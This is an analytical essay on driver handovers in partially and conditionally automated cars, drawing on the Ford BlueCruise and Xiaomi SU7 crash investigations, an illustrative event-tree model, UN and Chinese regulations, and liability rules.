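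In San Antonio, the Ford was doing 120 km/h on a straight, lit road, and the stopped car was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. To stop at 6 m/s², the driver had to start braking 93 metres away. That left about 9 seconds to see the car, realise that it wasn't moving and react. It is hard to tell that a distant car is stopped, because it hardly seems to grow as one approaches. Its image expands at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the rate is 16 times as high at 100 metres as at 400.

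The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds he looked mostly at the screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, with very brief looks ahead between them. The monitor gave an alert only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. It therefore classified him as attentive until impact.

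The driver in Philadelphia was driving at about 115 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h (45 mph). She had been drinking, and an image from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The monitor recorded her as looking at the road because the phone was in the same direction.

The Ford's speed left its driver much less time to react. The stopped car was visible from at least 160 metres, unless other traffic was in the way. A driver braking at 6 m/s² would have had about 2.3 seconds to notice it and react at the Ford's speed, compared with 6.3 seconds at the speed limit. Another car had swerved out of the lane ahead of the Ford and may have blocked the driver's view of the stopped car, leaving even less time. NTSB concluded that the driver had adequate opportunity to respond, but that is much easier to accept for someone driving at the limit.

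Automatic correction failed in both crashes for reasons Ford knew about. Above 105 km/h (65 mph), its adaptive cruise control deliberately ignored vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford said this was to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Emergency braking was available, but only for detections at the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary car at the lowest confidence level, 0.4 seconds before impact. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, and it isn't clear whether the driver received it.

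False braking is a real problem, but its harm may be limited. NHTSA investigated complaints about Teslas that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead. It closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, though it added that this didn't rule out a defect. A system that can't brake for a stopped car at motorway speed relies completely on the driver to do so, which is a poor choice when a fifth of a second of attention can be enough to pass its driver-monitoring check.

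Driver monitoring that added up short glances away from the road might have prevented the San Antonio crash. NTSB recommended that Ford add this, along with a way to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. In Philadelphia, a lower speed would have helped both the driver and the car. BlueCruise let drivers set a cruising speed well above the limit, and a reduced limit in roadworks did not by itself stop hands-free driving.

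Emergency braking could also have made the San Antonio crash far less severe. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 100 km/h (62 mph). Above that speed, they only have to start braking. If the Ford had started braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) at the stopping distance for 100 km/h, it would have hit the other car at about 63 km/h. According to research cited by NTSB, that lower speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

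### The Xiaomi SU7

In the Xiaomi crash, the driver responded quickly, but the warning came too late. On 29 March 2025, an SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its Navigate on Autopilot system on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and caught fire, killing three people.

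Gizmochina (2025) lists the times Xiaomi published. At 22:44:24 the system detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow down. At 22:44:25 the driver took over, steering left and pressing the brake pedal to 31%. A second later the pedal was at 38%, and the impact came between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. Because the log uses whole seconds, the warning could have come about 2 to 4 seconds before the crash. The next table shows how much this range matters, assuming the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h.

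| Warning before impact | Distance to the barrier | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | 8.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 89 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 4 s | 118 m | 4.4 m/s² |

With 4 seconds, the car could have stopped quite comfortably if it had braked properly at once. With 2 seconds, it would have had to brake almost as hard as a car can on dry asphalt, starting the moment the warning came. Either way, there was too little time for a handover, even though this driver responded faster than the average person in a simulator. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had earlier alerted the driver for apparently not holding the wheel, but a slow response doesn't explain the crash.

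Detection and correction failed. The car lost only 19 km/h between the warning and the impact, an average deceleration of at most 2.6 m/s². If the warning came 3 seconds before impact and the driver took over a second later, braking at 7 m/s² from then on would have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h. Drivers often brake too gently when they are startled and also steering, so the car should add the missing braking. Recognising the roadworks earlier would have been better still. Ten seconds' notice at 116 km/h requires a range of 322 metres, so the car would probably have needed a map that showed the closure.

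According to Newswav's *Xiaomi confirms fatal SU7 EV crash in Autopilot mode in China*, the car was a standard SU7, which lacks the lidar of the more expensive version. Lidar might have detected the barriers sooner, but the published times aren't enough to tell. Those times also come from the manufacturer, which has an interest in how people interpret them. Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that authorities in Tongling had set up a special investigation team. An official reconstruction would need to establish when the barriers first came within sensor range, because Xiaomi's timeline starts only when the system reacted.

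### What crash reports leave out

Crash reports seldom include successful takeovers. Less than 20 minutes before the Tempe crash, the Uber system alerted the same operator that it was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later. The San Antonio driver received two requests to put his hands on the wheel earlier in his journey, and he did so within 2 seconds each time. Investigators know about these responses only because they examined the data after a fatal crash.

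Crashes alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA's figure of 82% for late or absent braking covers only drivers who crashed, and most drivers who braked in time did not crash. Suppose 1,000 drivers met similar hazards and 50 crashed. If 82% of those 50 braked late or not at all, that is 41 drivers, or about 4% of everyone who met a hazard. If 100,000 drivers had met hazards and the same 50 had crashed, the crash reports would be identical, but the share would be about 0.04%.

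The number of crashes is uncertain too. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents under the US rules for Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Much of this gap probably comes from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send data automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla's count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

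Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing the distance driven with the automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report that distance, and was still waiting in March 2026. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more data about partial automation. It also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

Researchers can work around the missing distances by comparing whole groups of cars. NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models that found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. This method doesn't require knowing whether the system was on in each crash, but it can hide an effect if owners seldom use partial automation.

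The crash investigations include no figure for takeovers per kilometre. The BATON recordings of everyday Level 2 driving allow a rough estimate. They contain 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours, or about 11 an hour, which would be one every 5.4 kilometres at an assumed average speed of 60 km/h. Many were probably routine, so this rate is a poor measure of how often drivers have to take over to avoid danger. To measure that, a manufacturer would have to record the distance driven with the system on, every takeover and the reason for it, and every hazard that neither the driver nor the car dealt with in time.

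## Deciding whether a driver may serve as the fallback

Detection, takeover, braking and stopping can each fail, and a design may be strong in one and weak in another. An event tree combines them by following a set of anomalies through each step of the car's response and counting how many end in a crash.

### An event tree with invented numbers

Suppose a fleet of Level 3 cars encounters 1,000 anomalies that would each cause a crash if neither the car nor the driver responded. The rates in this example are invented.

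1. The monitor detects 900 of the anomalies and misses 100.
2. Drivers take over in 95% of the detected cases, or 855. Of these takeovers, 1% end in a crash, which makes 8.6 crashes.
3. In the other 45 detected cases, the car stops by itself. The stop fails and ends in a crash 2% of the time, which adds 0.9.
4. Emergency braking prevents a crash in 80 of the 100 cases the monitor missed. The other 20 are crashes.

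The total is about 29 crashes, 20 of them from missed detections. As a formula:

crashes per anomaly = d × [t × c + (1 − t) × s] + (1 − d) × (1 − b)

Here d is the share of anomalies detected, t the share of takeover requests that drivers answer, c the crash rate after a takeover, s the failure rate of automatic stops, and b the share of undetected anomalies in which emergency braking prevents a crash. The table shows the effect of halving each kind of failure separately.

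| Change | Crashes per 1,000 anomalies |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 |
| Emergency braking fails in 10% of missed cases, down from 20% | 19.5 |
| The monitor misses 5% of anomalies, down from 10% | 20.0 |
| 0.5% of takeovers end in a crash, down from 1% | 25.2 |
| 1% of automatic stops fail, down from 2% | 29.0 |
| 2.5% of drivers don't respond, down from 5% | 29.2 |

Better detection or better emergency braking prevents about ten crashes. Getting more drivers to respond prevents almost none, because the car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond, and in this example a stop is nearly as safe as a takeover. A manufacturer with these figures should spend on sensors and brakes before louder alarms.

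That ranking depends on the inputs. If 5% of takeovers ended in a crash, takeovers would cause 43 of 64 total crashes. Takeovers become the largest source of crashes once their crash rate exceeds 2.3%. Simulator experiments have produced rates from 0 to 60%, depending on how hard the scenario was, so a designer can't simply assume 1%.

### What the simple tree leaves out

Averages can hide failures that happen together. In the next table, the monitor still misses 100 of the 1,000 anomalies and emergency braking would still work in 80% of the 1,000 situations, but both do worse in fog.

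| Weather | Anomalies | Missed by the monitor | Missed cases saved by braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Fog | 200 | 60 | 40% | 36 |

Missed detections now cause 40 crashes, twice as many as before, although neither average has changed. The remedy is to draw separate trees for conditions that affect several steps at once, such as fog, darkness or a drowsy driver, and add up the results.

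The analysis also needs a branch for false alarms. If the monitor made 9,000 unnecessary takeover requests alongside the 900 necessary ones, and one unnecessary request in 1,000 led to a crash, the false alarms would add nine crashes. That would cancel nearly all the benefit of halving missed detections, which is often the purpose of a more sensitive threshold.

The tree also gives the risk per anomaly, but the risk to the public depends on crashes per kilometre. With one anomaly every 10,000 km, 29 crashes per 1,000 anomalies means about one crash every 340,000 km. Software that halved the number of anomalies per kilometre would also halve the crash rate, even if the probabilities in the tree stayed the same.

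### UN Regulation 185 and its global companion

An event tree can form part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Manufacturers must submit a safety case under two United Nations texts that delegates voted for in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, Global Technical Regulation 26 contains the same technical requirements but also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

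Regulation 185 and the global regulation take effect differently. Regulation 185 can't take effect until the end of January 2027, because the United Nations treaty notice of 30 July allows six months for objections, and it will not bind a country that has objected or opted out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The global regulation has no such date, because it has legal effect only where a country writes it into national rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that decides it can't do so must give its reason in writing.

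Both texts separate systems that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from systems that don't (ADSF-2). According to AUTOCRYPT's summary of the takeover rules for ADSF-1, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to what the regulations call a mitigated risk condition, which normally means stopping.

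The readiness check assesses whether the user is "suitably engaged", based partly on where they are looking. Guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs divides the relevant area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, looking at one zone may be enough, so a driver might pass the check while reading the speedometer.

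Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC consider the adopted text too loose. GlobalAutoRegs lists the amendments they proposed in September and October 2026.

| Situation | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Too little time for a safe handover | The car stops by itself and doesn't start a handover |
| Early notice that a takeover is coming | It doesn't count as the start of the handover |
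| Handover begins | A visual signal, with sound or vibration, continues until the handover ends; the car's own entertainment is suspended |
| The user is slow to respond | The warning gets stronger |
| The user starts to drive | The car gives up control gradually, and may increase it again if the response is unsafe |
| Time runs out and the user isn't suitably engaged | The car ends the handover and stops |

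The proposals would also require the user to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately. The proposal on insufficient time matters most because it would stop a manufacturer from counting a takeover request made 2 seconds before the car reaches a barrier as a fallback. Several of the others would bring the new rules closer to the fixed sequence in UN Regulation 157.

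None of this is binding yet. The group that will consider amendments will hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its final drafts may come as late as January 2029. The first cars approved under Regulation 185 will probably have to meet only the looser text.

The official guidance is also unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. A proposal in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that a system must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving its operating conditions, whether or not it has a fallback user. But in July the drafters removed provisions on the choice of stopping place from the guidance on failed stops, and postponed the question of what to do when a car's choice contributes to a later collision.

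### China's mandatory standard

China has gone further in one respect, by specifying in detail how a Level 3 car must monitor its driver. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes GB 44721-2026, which the authorities issued on 30 July 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. At Level 3 it must also monitor whether the user can take over, and manufacturers must inform and train users.

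The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. *China updated GB standard for intelligent and connected vehicle safety requirements* (2026) lists the changes in the draft, including a revised annex on monitoring takeover capability and a new annex on Level 3 driving on expressways.

The February draft required the car to move out of the way of traffic and stop if the driver didn't respond, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that this includes changing lanes and brings Level 3 closer to Level 4. In the event tree, such a rule should lower the failure rate of automatic stops, though the lane changes add some risk. It also makes the design less dependent on the driver, because the car can also reach safety on its own.

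China's industry ministry says the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the global regulation and adds national ones. The standard's confirmation tests use separate national standards for track, road and simulation, while the United Nations texts rely less on strict tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Testing a handover

Each kind of test can supply different numbers for the tree.

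On a track, engineers can stage the same lane closure or sensor fault many times and measure the driver's response exactly. They can also use a foam car so that a failed takeover hurts nobody. However, the drivers expect something to happen.

Tests on public roads involve real traffic, weather and driver boredom, and motorway exits provide plenty of routine handovers. But engineers can't safely stage dangerous handovers on public roads, so these tests provide little evidence about the crash rate after an urgent takeover request.

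Simulation can cover both. In a driving simulator, a real person takes over in a virtual emergency. In a fully virtual test, software also plays the driver, and engineers can run a million versions of the scene with different speeds, distances and grip. The results are only as good as the driver model, so if its takeover times come from alert volunteers, every run will simulate an alert driver.

Under the draft guidance for the United Nations rules, manufacturers should test people who represent the expected users, not only engineers. The authority's confirmatory tests may take place within the operating conditions, at their boundary or outside them. Boundary tests suit handovers especially well. For example, an assessor could drive the car towards the point where the lane markings end and check when it requests a takeover, whether it detects that the driver is looking down, and what it does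 if nobody responds.

The guidance lets the manufacturer choose the number of participants but encourages it to explain the choice with a calculation. For example, if 60 people each take over once and nobody crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. In the event tree, that uncertainty corresponds to a range of 29 to 64 crashes. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 people without a crash, all facing a hazard as difficult as the ones owners will meet.

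No short test can reproduce months of ownership. A driver who has had a stroke can't take part in one, although testers can check the car's response by having someone sit still and ignore every warning. The United Kingdom has pointed out that the rules also have gaps, with some requirements in Regulation 185 lacking a matching assessment and vice versa.

Monitoring cars after sale can fill part of the gap, if near misses predict crashes. The European Commission tested this on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but a measure that recognises crashes in general may not recognise a bad takeover, and neither of these would detect a driver who swerves into an empty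 lane without looking.

### Three views of the driver as fallback

Supporters of Level 3 can argue that it uses people for what they do well. The car monitors the road, and a driver given half a minute's notice interprets a police officer's gesture or a makeshift sign. If the driver is asleep, the car still stops. In the event tree, removing the driver and having the car stop after every detected anomaly raises total crashes from 29 to 38.

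This advantage exists only because automatic stops in the example fail twice as often as takeovers. If automatic stops failed in 0.5% of cases, a car that always stopped by itself would have 24.5 crashes and one that asked the driver would have 28.8, so asking the driver would make the car less safe. The better choice also depends on the anomaly. Before a motorway exit, a takeover is easy and a stop leaves the car beside fast traffic, so the car should ask the driver first. When debris appears 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car should brake by itself.

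The case for attentive supervision at Level 2 is that a driver who is watching the road may still catch the 100 anomalies that the monitor misses. In the Volvo track tests, 55 of the 76 drivers who got no help from the car (72%) avoided the obstacle. If supervising drivers dealt with 72 of the 100 missed anomalies, and emergency braking prevented a crash in four fifths of the rest, missed detections would cause about 6 crashes instead of 20. This is a strong argument, and critics of Level 2 tend to focus on the drivers who crashed.

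Relying on the driver as the fallback works only while drivers keep watching and the car still detects most problems. A cheaper Level 2 system might miss 300 anomalies in 1,000. If drivers caught only half of those after months of uneventful use, missed detections alone would lead to 30 crashes. Studies of owners give good reason to expect drivers' attention to decline in this way, though they don't measure by how much. The law makes no allowance for this decline and holds a Level 2 driver responsible throughout.

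Some would not rely on the driver at all, because a Level 3 car must be able to reach safety alone in case nobody responds. Once it can do that dependably, they argue, a takeover request adds delay, possible confusion and a startled person at the wheel. This is probably the best of the three arguments for urgent hazards, and it will get stronger as automatic stops improve. It is weaker on what happens after the stop, since driverless taxis have blocked junctions and depended on remote staff to get moving again. A private car with a licensed owner on board has a simpler solution, which is to stop somewhere safe and let the owner drive away when ready.

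On these arguments, a driver may serve as the fallback for an anomaly if there is enough time for a slow driver to take over, if the car can still reach safety when the driver doesn't respond, and if takeovers of that kind end in a crash less often than automatic stops. A planned motorway exit can meet all three conditions, but a missed detection can't meet the first, however well the takeover request is designed.

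### Who is liable during the takeover

Legal responsibility is awkward to assign in the seconds after a takeover request, because the car is still driving but has asked the driver to take over. FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is performing the driving task. On that principle, the manufacturer stays responsible until the driver has taken over.

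China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators published in August 2026, treats traffic offences similarly. If a car breaks the rules while its automated driving is active, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation. A manufacturer that thinks the automation had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. A car whose automation is switched off counts as an ordinary car. The manufacturer's or importer's responsibility therefore seems to end when the system switches off, not when it issues a takeover request.

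Compensation for a crash is a separate matter. Under September 2026 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, courts apply ordinary civil and traffic law, and victims can claim against the producer or seller if a defect in the car caused the crash. With driver assistance, a victim may be able to claim from both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm.

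Suppose a car requests a takeover 4 seconds before it would hit a barrier. The driver takes the wheel after 3 seconds and hits the barrier a second later. The driver responded in an ordinary time but had no real chance to avoid the crash, and the late request may count as a defect. Under a rule based only on the moment of impact, the driver would still be at fault because the automation was off by then. The court needs to know when the car detected the barrier, when it made the request and when it gave up control. The Chinese guidance allows courts to order manufacturers to hand over complete event records for this purpose. Records accurate only to a second would leave much of this case unresolved.

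British and German law treat the interval after a takeover request differently. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. That immunity continues for a set period after the request and then ends, whether or not the person has responded. German law requires the driver to take over without undue delay when the system requests it, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The British rule is easier to apply, but if the period is too short for drivers who respond slowly, they become responsible for a car they aren't yet ready to drive.

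If responsibility passes to the driver when the system switches off, manufacturers also have an incentive to make it switch off just before impact, so that the driver is blamed. The proposed United Nations amendment would make this harder by requiring the system to keep the car under safe control until the handover is complete.

### Where carmakers stand in late 2026

The two German manufacturers best known for Level 3 have each dropped it from a revised model. Mercedes-Benz left DRIVE PILOT out of the S-Class it revised in early 2026, and BMW removed Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series. News reports attribute both decisions mainly to high costs and weak demand.

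Those reasons are plausible. BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h and Mercedes-Benz's up to 95, so owners could use them mostly in slow motorway traffic. If an owner pays €6,000 for such an option and uses it to read for three hours a month over four years, each hour costs about €42. A hands-free Level 2 system works at higher speeds on more roads and needs less backup hardware, and many buyers may hardly notice the legal difference. However, neither the original launches nor the retreat after weak sales is evidence of whether the handovers were safe or whether a driver can serve as the fallback.

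Chinese manufacturers, by contrast, are moving towards Level 3. In December 2025 the government allowed the first two Level 3 models onto selected roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h. Volkswagen is also working towards Level 3 in China. Government policy explains much of this. A plan that nine Chinese agencies issued in September 2026 aims for large-scale use of automated driving by 2030, and the new mandatory standard sets out what manufacturers will have to build.

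The standard may also make Level 3 more expensive. A car that has to change lanes and park clear of traffic without help needs sensors that detect vehicles far behind it, and brakes and steering that still work after a fault. A Level 4 car needs the same equipment, so a manufacturer that has paid for it will have less reason to rely on the driver, at least on roads where the car can already reach safety alone.
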